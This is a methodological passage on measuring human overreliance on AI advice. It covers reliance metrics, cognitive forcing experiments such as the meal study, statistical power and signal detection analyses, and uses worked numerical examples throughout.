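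Suppose a single clue favours answer A over answer B by odds of 2 to 1. A woman who knows only this clue should be about 67% confident in A. The AI has only the same clue and also recommends A at 2 to 1. If she treats the two opinions as independent, she multiplies the odds to get 4 to 1, and her confidence rises to 80% although she has no new evidence. If A is wrong, she is now more confident in a wrong answer. Her answer was A both before and after she saw the AI's recommendation, so no measure based on disagreement includes the trial.

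Double-counting can also make people switch. Suppose she knows a second clue, which favours B by 3 to 1. Together the clues favour B by 3 to 2, so her first answer is B. The AI has only the first clue and recommends A. If she counts the first clue again, the odds become 4 to 3 in favour of A, and she changes her answer. If B was right, this trial does lower RSR.

In Kong and colleagues' mathematical model, a person who fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap between its evidence and her own can do worse with its help than alone. This can happen when she already has more than half of the AI's evidence and the AI is weak enough. At 90% overlap, the AI's evidence must be at least 80% as informative as her own for its help to improve her accuracy.

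Their data give this theory only limited support. They analysed 2,199 answers from 315 online workers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have, and the researchers could rule out that the workers completely ignored the overlap.

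The workers and the models shared little evidence, so this wasn't a demanding test of correlation neglect. Estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, too low for the data to show precisely how well people allowed for it. Overlap was higher in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Double-counting is a plausible way for an AI to entrench shared errors, but this experiment doesn't show that it commonly does so.

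Even a first answer may not be free of AI influence, because repeated use of an AI could change the answers people give before seeing its advice. Von Felten and colleagues had originally planned to study how advice changed people's answers within a trial, but added an analysis of changes over time when they noticed this possibility. One of their two AI models had learned from data with too many dengue cases. Someone who has repeatedly seen such a model suggest dengue may start to suggest it first. If the model then gives the same answer, the match looks like a coincidence, even though the AI led the person to that answer.

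Researchers can look for these effects with small additions to a two-stage experiment. They can ask participants how confident they are before and after the advice, as *Adjust for Trust* does, and check whether confidence rises when the AI agrees with a wrong answer. They can also ask a separate group to reconsider their first answers without any advice. If that group corrects some mistakes that people with the AI leave unchanged, the AI's agreement is probably discouraging people from reconsidering.

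### Three views of the same outcomes

Raees and Papangelis group the definitions in the literature into three views. The traditional view compares the final answer with the AI's prediction. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, and the dominance view comes from Cabitza and colleagues, who wanted to measure how much a technology changes people's decisions for better or worse. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten use the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

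The table gives the label for each combination of right and wrong answers, with the number of trials from the constructed data. A dash means the case has no label under that view.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial underreliance | 0 |
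| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 72 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance | 168 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 90 |
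| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | – | Detrimental underreliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 560 |

When a question has more than two options, this scheme can count a rejected AI prediction as overreliance, because it records only whether an answer was right or wrong. Of the 80 trials in the top row, people kept the AI's wrong answer on 30, switched to it on 30, and rejected it but kept a different wrong answer on 20. Under the traditional label, all 80 count as overreliance. Adding the 30 trials on which people abandoned a right answer gives 110 ÷ 200, or 55%, although people accepted only 45% of the wrong predictions.

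To avoid this, researchers need to record which answer people chose as well as whether it was right. If they also publish the number of trials for each combination of first answer, AI prediction and final answer, readers can calculate whichever rate they prefer.

The dominance labels take some getting used to. Correcting a mistake by following right advice is "beneficial overreliance", although most other researchers would simply call it appropriate. The view also summarises its results as odds ratios instead of percentages. In the version that Casolin and colleagues give, the ratio for automation bias divides the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping it. Both odds are calculated over all trials with the AI:

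automation bias = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (90 ÷ 910) = 0.31

A value above 1 means that people abandon right answers after wrong AI advice more often than they keep them. The ratio for the constructed participants is well below 1. Their corresponding ratio for rejecting right advice is 0.38, so when their own answer is wrong, they also accept right advice more often than they reject it.

The automation-bias ratio uses the same 30 and 90 trials as RSR, but it also depends on how many other trials the experiment contains. If the calculation included only the 200 wrong-AI trials, the ratio would be 0.22 instead of 0.31, even though nobody behaved differently. RSR does not depend on those other trials and is easier to interpret.

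### Figures that combine right and wrong advice

Many papers also report how often people follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. One measure of this is the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's prediction. In the constructed data it is (90 + 728) ÷ 1,000, or 81.8%. Final accuracy is also 81.8%, but only because people happened to accept as many wrong predictions (90) as they replaced with the right answer.

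The switch fraction, or switch rate, is the percentage of initial disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer. People disagreed with the AI on 410 trials and switched on 228, which gives 55.6%. Kong and colleagues use the similar term "switching rate" for the percentage of *all* trials on which the decision changed, which would be 22.8% here.

Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report an agreement fraction, and eight report a switch fraction. Neither measures whether the advice people followed was right. The combined switch rate of 55.6% comes from a rate of 35% for wrong predictions and 70% for right ones, so people were twice as likely to switch when the AI was right. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) describe this pattern more precisely. A more accurate AI would raise the combined rate even if the other two stayed the same, because the AI would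 be right in more of the disagreements.

Accuracy with initial disagreement, which five of the reviewed experiments use, is more informative. It is the share of initial disagreements that end in a right answer, here (90 + 168) ÷ 410, or 62.9%. Accuracy would have been 58.5% if participants had always switched to the AI's answer and 29.3% if they had never switched. The constructed participants did better than both, so they must have had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

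The appendix to the review adds another formula for overreliance. Raees and Papangelis count the right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, as in RSR, but divide by all initial disagreements. This gives 30 ÷ 410, or 7.3%. Dividing the same 30 mistakes by the 120 right answers at risk gives 25%. Most of the 410 disagreements involve right predictions, on which nobody could overrely, so the formula makes overreliance look rarer when the AI makes more correct predictions. Its result shouldn't be compared with any of the other rates.

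### When the answer is a number

People rarely adopt an AI's numerical estimate exactly. If someone values a house at £300,000, sees an AI estimate of £400,000 and settles on £330,000, it makes little sense to ask whether she accepted the prediction. The usual measure is the weight of advice (WOA), which shows how far she moved towards it:

WOA = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

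Here the weight is 30,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it in full. The appendix by Raees and Papangelis inverts this fraction, which would give 3.3 for the same person and no result for someone who ignored the advice.

If the first estimate equals the AI's, the measure's denominator is zero and the trial is excluded, just as RSR excludes coincidental agreement. Because the measure uses absolute values, it also doesn't distinguish moving towards the advice from moving away from it. Someone who reacts to the £400,000 estimate by lowering her own to £270,000 also gets 0.3, although she moved away from the advice. Researchers should check for such cases before averaging.

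A high weight isn't necessarily overreliance, because giving some weight to imperfect advice often improves an estimate. If the house is worth £350,000, the woman and the AI are each off by £50,000, and a weight of 0.5 would have brought her to the right figure. If it is worth £310,000, her first estimate was only £10,000 out, and moving to £330,000 doubled her error. Researchers can compare people's errors before and after the advice, but one result is little evidence of whether the weight was sensible. To judge that, they need to know how accurate the person and the AI usually are.

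They also need to know how much evidence the person and the AI share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the expected error of someone who treats overlapping advice as independent. Suppose the AI has half of the person's evidence and nothing else, and neither has prior information. The person should give the AI's advice no weight. If she thinks its evidence is independent, she will give the advice a seemingly moderate weight of one third, and her expected squared error will be 11% higher than if she had ignored it.

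## Comparing the rate between conditions

The overreliance rate depends on the design of the trials, so a figure such as 50% is hard to judge by itself. Researchers largely avoid this problem by comparing two versions of an interface. They assign people to the versions at random, show everyone the same wrong predictions, and check whether the difference in the rate is too large to be due to chance. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is a useful example, partly because its results look different depending on the comparison.

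### The interfaces in the meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues studied whether cognitive forcing lowers overreliance. Cognitive forcing is an interface feature that makes people think before they accept advice, such as a delay or a required first answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to catch their own mistakes. It is based on dual-process theory. According to dual-process theory, people make most decisions with quick rules of thumb and reason carefully only when something prompts them to. On this account, people who see a suggestion with an explanation often evaluate neither and act on a general impression of how competent the AI is. Vasconcelos and colleagues prefer to describe forcing as making people spend effort that they would otherwise have saved by following the AI.

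The experiment compared six interfaces in three groups.

| Group | Interface | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI | The picture of the meal and two menus |
| Explained advice | Explanation | The AI's suggestion straight away, with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity |
| Explained advice | Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's stated confidence when it was unsure |
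| Cognitive forcing | On demand | The suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button |
| Cognitive forcing | Update | The suggestion and explanation only after giving a first answer, which they could then change |
| Cognitive forcing | Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |

Each person answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different interface in each block, and the AI was wrong on three questions per block. The analysis covers 199 people and leaves out 12 others who saw only exploratory interfaces that the paper doesn't report.

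### Scoring one choice or both

Because each answer consisted of two choices, the researchers could score the ingredient that people removed or the complete swap. On wrong-AI trials, the results were as follows. (The percentages are adjusted averages, so they don't always add up to 100.)

| Wrong-AI trials | Explained advice | Cognitive forcing | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ingredient to remove** | | | |
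| Followed the AI | 64% | 48% | Yes (p = .003) |
| Chose a different wrong answer | 27% | 26% | No |
| Chose the right answer | 8% | 27% | Yes (p < .0001) |
| **Complete swap** | | | |
| Followed the AI | 30% | 26% | No |
| Chose a different wrong answer | 68% | 65% | No |
| Chose the right answer | 3% | 9% | Yes (p = .003) |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points when scored by the ingredient removed, but by a statistically insignificant four points when scored by the complete swap. The two scores differ on trials where people removed the ingredient the AI had wrongly picked but chose a replacement other than its top one. With explained advice, people removed the wrong ingredient on 64% of trials and matched the AI's complete suggestion on only 30%, so these trials made up 34% of the total. The complete-swap score counts them as the person's own error, although the AI offered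 four ranked replacements and someone could take its advice seriously without matching it exactly.

The ingredient is the better score for measuring overreliance here because the researchers planted the AI's error there. It still matters whether they chose that score before seeing the data, since choosing between two scores afterwards gives two chances of finding an effect. The choice matters less in this case because their hypothesis concerned accuracy on trials where the AI was wrong, and forcing raised that accuracy on both scores. Only the narrower claim that forcing reduced overreliance depends on scoring the ingredient.

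The statistically insignificant result also doesn't show that forcing had no effect on complete swaps. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about four. For the ingredient, the interval is a reduction of about six to 26 points. A reduction of around ten points would be compatible with both intervals.

### What a no-AI group adds

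When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with forcing as with explained advice, but the no-AI group did best, finding it 49% of the time. The wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points with explained advice and by 22 with forcing, so forcing prevented a little under half of the loss. For complete swaps, accuracy was 18% without AI, 9% with forcing and 3% with explained advice.

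A no-AI group can also show whether an error comes from the advice or from the people receiving it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Recommendations from a biased algorithm led both groups to choose the police more often when the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. People who received no advice showed no such bias, so the recommendations must have introduced it rather than matched a bias participants already had.

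If a study has no unaided group for comparison, its figures can exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study that compared readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the gap was about 60 points. That gap includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones, and the comparison can't separate the two.

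### The cost on correct predictions

Across all trials, forcing and explained advice did not differ significantly. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with explained advice, and made the best complete swap 33% and 35% of the time. If forcing improved accuracy so much on wrong-AI trials, it must have lowered it on the others. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the trials, so one can work out roughly how often people were right on the remaining three quarters:

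explained advice: 56% = (0.25 × 8%) + (0.75 × 72%)

cognitive forcing: 57% = (0.25 × 27%) + (0.75 × 67%)

Forcing raised people's accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions. The five points are only an estimate from rounded averages, but even a small loss matters because correct predictions are more common. If the same gains and losses applied to an aid that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost four points (0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.8). The gains and losses would cancel out with an aid that was right about 79% of the time. People might well behave differently with a more accurate aid, but an experiment with a 75% accurate one makes forcing look better than it would in many real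 settings.

People may also dislike forcing. Participants rated the forcing interfaces as significantly more complex than explained advice, and Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites Buçinca as saying that they disliked the interventions. The dislike seems to have been mild, because when participants were asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, their average ratings were 3.62 out of 5 for forcing and 3.78 for explained advice, not a significant difference. In the "on demand" design, someone who never clicks the button can't be misled by a wrong suggestion, so this interface could lower the overreliance rate without making anyone better at judging advice.

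### Several answers from one person

Suppose 100 people use an interface and each answers six wrong-AI trials. The 600 answers are not independent, because some people follow an AI much more readily than others. If someone has accepted five wrong predictions in a row, their sixth answer adds little information. Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into a more and a less overreliant half, and could predict from a person's behaviour early in the session which half they would belong to later on.

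The within-person correlation expresses how alike one person's answers are, compared with answers from different people. At 0, a person's answers are no more alike than those of strangers. At 1, each person either accepts every wrong prediction or rejects every one. The design effect converts this correlation into a loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (trials per person − 1) × within-person correlation

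With six trials and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + (5 × 0.3) = 2.5. The 600 answers are equivalent to only 600 ÷ 2.5 = 240 independent ones.

This determines how small an effect the experiment can find. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5% significance level, the smallest difference they can detect with that power is approximately:

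2.8 × √(2 × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ effective answers per condition)

Near a rate of 50%, this comes to 2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 240) = 0.128, or about 13 percentage points. Someone who ignored the correlation and used all 600 answers would get eight points and plan too small a study.

| People per condition | Wrong-AI trials each | Design effect | Effective answers per condition | Smallest detectable difference |
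|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.6 | 188 | 14 points |
| 100 | 6 | 2.5 | 240 | 13 points |
| 100 | 12 | 4.3 | 279 | 12 points |
| 200 | 6 | 2.5 | 480 | 9 points |
| 650 | 6 | 2.5 | 1,560 | 5 points |

Recruiting more people helps much more than giving each person more trials. Doubling the number of people lowers the smallest detectable difference by four points, while doubling the trials from six to 12 lowers it by only one. With 100 people per condition and a correlation of 0.3, the smallest detectable difference would not fall below about 11 points, however many trials each person completed.

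Having each person use both interfaces also improves precision, because a person's general readiness to follow the AI affects both rates and cancels out when they are compared. With 100 people in total, three wrong-AI trials on each interface and the same correlation, the smallest detectable difference would be just under 10 points, as long as the change of interface affects everyone about equally. With 200 people who each use one interface, it is 13 points.

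When the same people use both interfaces, one can change how they behave with the other. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues alternated blocks with and without timers. Participants who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the timers disappeared, so the researchers used separate groups for the two conditions in the second experiment. Some people in that experiment received a random mix of no advice, immediate advice and advice after a first answer. Without time pressure, this group overrelied on immediate advice significantly more than people who received it on every question. A rate from a mixed session may therefore not apply to a product that always presents advice the same way.

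### Mixed-effects models

The design effect is useful for planning a study. To analyse the results, researchers usually fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average for each condition while allowing for stable differences between people. In its simplest form, it treats each answer as a sum:

answer = average for the condition + this person's general tendency + remaining variation

The condition's average, which the researchers want to compare, is the "fixed effect". The person's tendency is a "random effect", because the participants are a sample from a larger population. Buçinca and colleagues used this kind of model. It suited their data, in which some participants had used two forcing interfaces while others had used one forcing interface and one with explained advice. When each trial's outcome is yes or no, many researchers use a logistic version, which models the odds of acceptance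 and so can't predict a rate below 0% or above 100%.

The paper also reports chi-squared tests on 663 wrong-AI answers. These tests deserve less weight because they treat every answer as independent, when the answers came in 221 blocks of three, each from one person. With a within-person correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, so the 663 answers would be worth about 414 independent ones. As a rough correction, the test statistics can be divided by 1.6. The ingredient result remains clearly significant, but the p-value for complete swaps rises from .001 to about .016, and it would rise further if the correction also accounted for people who contributed two blocks.

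The researchers found no significant differences among the three forcing interfaces, but one could still be considerably better than another. The 221 blocks were spread over five interfaces with AI, or about 44 each, which is only enough to detect differences of roughly 22 points or more.

### The same questions in every condition

Random assignment makes the people in each condition similar on average, but not the questions they answer. If one interface happens to be shown with meals where the AI's mistake is obvious, its overreliance rate will be lower for that reason alone. When the AI is wrong in only six trials, two or three easy ones are enough to distort the result.

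In the meal experiment, the questions with wrong AI predictions were apparently somewhat easier for people than the other questions. The no-AI group answered 49% of them correctly, compared with 42% of all questions, which implies about 40% on the rest. A larger sample of meals might not show the same pattern.

To compare the rate fairly, researchers can use the same wrong predictions on the same questions in every condition. If each person uses two interfaces, they can't answer the same question twice, so researchers divide the questions into two sets. Half of the participants get the first set with interface A and the second with interface B, and the other half get the reverse.

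Even then, the result applies most directly to the questions in the experiment. Buçinca and colleagues included a random effect for participants but not for meals, so their p-values account for the chance that they recruited unusual people but not that they chose unusual meals. A model can also include a random effect for questions, but six wrong-AI questions are too few to estimate it well. Researchers who want to generalise beyond their questions should use a larger pool and show each person a subset.

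### Many comparisons and the false positives they produce

At the usual 5% level, a test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of coming out significant. With three independent such tests, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. An experiment with six interfaces allows 15 pairwise comparisons, and most experiments also have several outcomes.

Buçinca and colleagues limited the problem by comparing the three groups of interfaces before looking at individual designs. For comparisons between pairs they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below .05 ÷ 3 = .017, the next below .05 ÷ 2 = .025, and the largest below .05. If the p-values are .004, .03 and .04, only the first comparison counts as significant.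 The procedure stops at the second, so the third isn't significant either, although .04 would have been significant as a single test.

A subtler error is to conclude that an effect differs between subgroups because it is significant in only one of them. The researchers split participants at the median of a short questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among people with a high need for cognition, forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the ingredient, from 77% to 57%. Among the others, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The reductions were 20 and 13 points, and the published statistics imply that the seven-point difference between them has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that forcing benefits people with a high need for cognition more. The results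 for complete swaps support this better, since only that group's accuracy improved significantly, but the difference between the groups still needs a direct test.

### Comparisons that mislead

The same subgroups show that a lower overreliance rate isn't always a sign of better judgement. When the AI's advice came with an explanation, people with a low need for cognition chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 50% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. But both groups chose the right ingredient about equally often (9% and 8%). The first group had a lower overreliance rate because they chose other wrong ingredients more than twice as often.

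Comparing overreliance rates can also be misleading when the aids differ in accuracy. Suppose a company replaces an aid that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, and the overreliance rate rises from 50% to 60%. The rate may have risen because the new aid's errors are harder to spot or because people check it less. But people now accept an average of six wrong predictions out of every 100 predictions the aid makes, down from 12.5. A fair comparison therefore needs both the overreliance rate and the number of wrong predictions accepted.

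Rates from different tasks are hardly comparable, because the number of options and how visible the errors are could by themselves make two studies differ by 20 points.

Terminology adds to the confusion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* uses "detrimental adherence" to mean following the AI when it is incorrect, which is the same as the overreliance rate, whereas papers that share the word "overreliance" may use different formulas. Names of interventions are also unreliable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, describes the meal experiment as having made users consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of that experiment's three forcing designs did that. Some studies don't report a comparable rate at all. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in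 medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found that studies measured clinicians' accuracy with AI much more often than their decisions to accept or reject its recommendations.

Pooling the raw answers of several studies can even reverse a result. In this constructed example, forcing lowers the rate by five points in each of two studies:

| | Explained advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Study with subtle errors | 180 of 300 (60%) | 495 of 900 (55%) |
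| Study with obvious errors | 225 of 900 (25%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Both studies pooled | 405 of 1,200 (34%) | 555 of 1,200 (46%) |

In the pooled data, forcing appears to raise overreliance by 12 points, because most of the answers with forcing came from the study with subtle errors. A meta-analysis avoids this by calculating the difference within each study and then averaging the differences, with more weight on the more precise ones.

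### Later experiments on cognitive forcing

The alien-medicine study by Swaroop and colleagues, who include Buçinca and Gajos, is the closest to a repeat of the meal experiment, though it tested only the "update" design. In its second experiment, the overreliance rate without time pressure was 41% when people saw the recommendation first and 36% when they answered first. This difference was not significant, and the standard errors are compatible with anything from a 16-point reduction to a six-point increase, so it doesn't contradict the meal experiment. With time pressure, the rates were 59% and 44% (p = .04), a gap close to the 16 points in the meal experiment. The researchers suggest that their puzzles were unfamiliar enough to make people think carefully anyway, which would reduce the effect of forcing.

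Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, published in 2025, tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with a suggestion with no explanation, but complete explanations reduced it more. In the meal experiment, by contrast, forcing did better than immediate advice with a full explanation. The two findings are compatible, since withholding part of an explanation is a different intervention from delaying all of it, and a path through a network is easy to check once someone has laid it out. Whether forcing works therefore depends on the kind of forcing and on the interface it is compared with.

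*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a less favourable result from psychiatry, where 373 participants judged patients' risk of violence with the help of biased AI recommendations. Three forcing interventions did not reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that a wrong judgement about someone's risk of violence is much harder to spot than a bowl of rice, and making people stop and think can only help if they are able to find the error. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles that people assign to language models, mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

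Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of interventions in general, not only forcing. They classified the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven of the studies they reviewed, negative in five and not explicit in six. Such a count is weaker evidence than a meta-analysis because it ignores the size and precision of each effect. A study with 100 people per condition and six wrong-AI trials per person would usually miss a true reduction of five points, and a count would list it as finding no effect.

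## Telling general willingness to accept from the ability to spot errors

A lower overreliance rate can mean that people have become better at spotting errors, or just that they accept less advice of any kind. A person who rejects every prediction has a rate of zero, but the rate doesn't reflect that they also lose all the help the AI could have given them.

In the constructed experiment with 1,000 trials, people switched to the AI's answer on 168 of the 240 disagreements in which it was right, and on 60 of the 170 in which it was wrong. Suppose the designers add a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and people switch on only 117 of the 240 and 30 of the 170. The overreliance rate falls from 45% to 30%, but the underreliance rate rises from 9% to 15.4%. If 12 of the 30 switches to wrong advice start from a right answer, accuracy falls from 81.8% to 78.5%. The warning would probably still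 look like a success in a paper that reported only the overreliance rate.

Researchers should therefore report both rates. If both fall, people's final choices separate right predictions from wrong ones better than before. If one falls while the other rises, as here, the direction of the changes doesn't show whether or how people's judgement of the advice changed.

### The accuracy that a level of reliance allows

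In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out how accurate people can be if they follow a given share of an AI's predictions. Their analysis covers one-stage tasks with two options, where rejecting a wrong prediction always gives the right answer.

Suppose an AI answers 30 questions and gets 20 of them (66.7%) right. Someone follows 20 of its predictions and rejects 10. At best, they reject the AI's 10 errors and get all 30 questions right. At worst, they reject 10 right predictions and follow all 10 wrong ones, which leaves them with 10 right answers. Someone who follows the AI 66.7% of the time can therefore have an accuracy anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

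Someone who follows 27 predictions, or 90%, rejects only three. Each rejection adds one right answer to the AI's 20 or takes one away, so the person ends up with between 17 and 23, an accuracy of 56.7% to 76.7%. In general, if people follow at least as large a share of predictions as the AI gets right:

lowest accuracy = AI accuracy − share of predictions rejected

highest accuracy = AI accuracy + share of predictions rejected

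*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with several of the same authors, gives a different range for the 90% case, 43.3% to 77.7%. This appears to be a mistake. An accuracy of 43.3% is 13 right answers out of 30, seven fewer than the AI's score, but rejecting three of the AI's predictions can lower the score by at most three.

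People who follow a smaller share of predictions than the AI gets right must be rejecting some correct ones, which lowers the highest accuracy they can reach. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who follows fewer than 80% of its predictions can't match its accuracy, however well they choose which ones to reject.

Schoeffer and colleagues also calculated what happens if people can't tell right predictions from wrong ones at all. They then follow the same share of both, and their expected accuracy is:

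(share followed × AI accuracy) + (share rejected × AI error rate)

With the AI that is 66.7% accurate, people who follow half of the predictions at random get 50% of the questions right, and people who follow 90% at random get 63.3%. An interface can therefore raise accuracy by 13 points just by persuading people to agree more often. But people who can't tell right predictions from wrong ones can't, on average, do better than the AI alone.

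Opposite behaviours can also produce the same accuracy. In another of the paper's examples, the AI is right 70% of the time, and people who follow half of its predictions at random reach 50% accuracy. One intervention leads them to follow only 30% of predictions, all of them correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct. Both interventions raise accuracy to 60%, but the overreliance rate is zero with the first and 100% with the second.

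In a two-option task, readers can work out both error rates from a paper that reports only the AI's accuracy, people's final accuracy and how often they followed the AI:

right predictions followed, as a share of all trials = (final accuracy + share followed + AI accuracy − 100%) ÷ 2

Schoeffer and colleagues applied this approach to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues. In one condition, the AI was right about 67.4% of the time, people followed it 85.9% of the time, and their accuracy was 61.5%. By the formula, people followed a right prediction in 57.4% of all cases, which means they followed about 85% of the right predictions and 87% of the wrong ones. They accepted right advice no more readily than wrong advice, so the 87% overreliance rate doesn't show a particular deference to wrong advice.

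Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance differently, as following a larger share of predictions than the AI gets right. By their definition, the person who followed 20 of the 30 predictions, including all ten wrong ones, did not overrely, because the AI also got 20 right.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure discernment separately from willingness to accept. It describes how people decide whether a signal is present when the evidence is uncertain, such as whether a faint mark on a radar screen is an aircraft. An operator who reports only the brightest marks will raise fewer false alarms than one who reports every mark, but will miss some aircraft, even if both are equally good at telling aircraft from noise.

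For AI advice, the "signal" in signal detection theory is that the advice is right. The theory assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less credible to a person. Right advice seems more credible on average, but some wrong advice seems more credible than some right advice. The person accepts advice if its apparent credibility is above a threshold.

In a two-stage experiment, researchers apply this to trials on which the person first disagreed with the AI. Switching to right advice is a hit, and switching to wrong advice is a false alarm. Two formulas turn these rates into sensitivity and criterion:

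d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make. It is zero if people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The criterion (c) is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the threshold is low, so people accept advice more readily.

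In the original constructed data, the hit rate is 168 ÷ 240 = 70% and the false alarm rate is 60 ÷ 170 = 35.3%:

d′ = 0.524 − (−0.377) ≈ 0.90

c = −½ × (0.524 − 0.377) ≈ −0.07

These people have some ability to tell right advice from wrong, and almost no general leaning towards accepting or rejecting it.

### How accuracy can rise without better judgement

Suppose that a second group sees the same predictions with explanations. When their first answer differs from the AI's, they switch to the AI's answer in 204 of the 240 cases where it is right and 94 of the 170 where it is wrong. In 54 of those 94 cases their first answer was right, and in the other 40 it was wrong in a different way. The table compares this group with the original group and the group that saw a warning.

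| | Warning | Original | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 49% | 70% | 85% |
| False alarm rate | 18% | 35% | 55% |
| Overreliance rate | 30% | 45% | 62% |
| Underreliance rate | 15.4% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Final accuracy | 78.5% | 81.8% | 83.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.48 | −0.07 | −0.58 |

The explanations led people to accept more advice but didn't make them more discerning. Accuracy still rose by 1.2 points, or 12 right answers in 1,000 trials. People gained 36 right answers on trials where the AI was right and lost 24 on trials where they had been right and the AI wrong. The other ten additional switches to wrong advice didn't affect accuracy because they replaced one wrong answer with another.

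The explanations produced a net gain in right answers because this AI is more accurate than the people using it. It could correct them on 240 trials and mislead them on only 120. If people had been as accurate as the AI, there would have been 180 of each, and with the same rates of switching, the explanations would have gained 27 right answers and lost 36. Even with the more accurate AI, the benefit is limited, because people who always switched to its answer would only match its 80% accuracy.

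The explanations raised both accuracy and the overreliance rate, so a researcher who looked at only one measure could conclude either that they helped or that they did harm. Which result matters more depends on the job. The extra accuracy may be worth having for someone who sorts a large number of routine cases, but an interface that lets 62% of the AI's errors through is a bad interface for someone whose job is to catch them.

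RSR and RAIR show the same pattern less directly. With explanations, RSR falls from 75% to 55% and RAIR rises from 70% to 85%. The theory also estimates whether these changes reflect better judgement or only a lower threshold for accepting the AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* similarly distinguishes between losses from following the AI too much or too little and losses from failing to tell cases apart.

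### Evidence from ten datasets

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this model to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks all had two options and included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 77% of the time overall.

When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63, so people were poor at recognising right advice and also reluctant to take any. They did not accept the AI's answers indiscriminately, but the averages exclude errors that people shared with the AI from the start.

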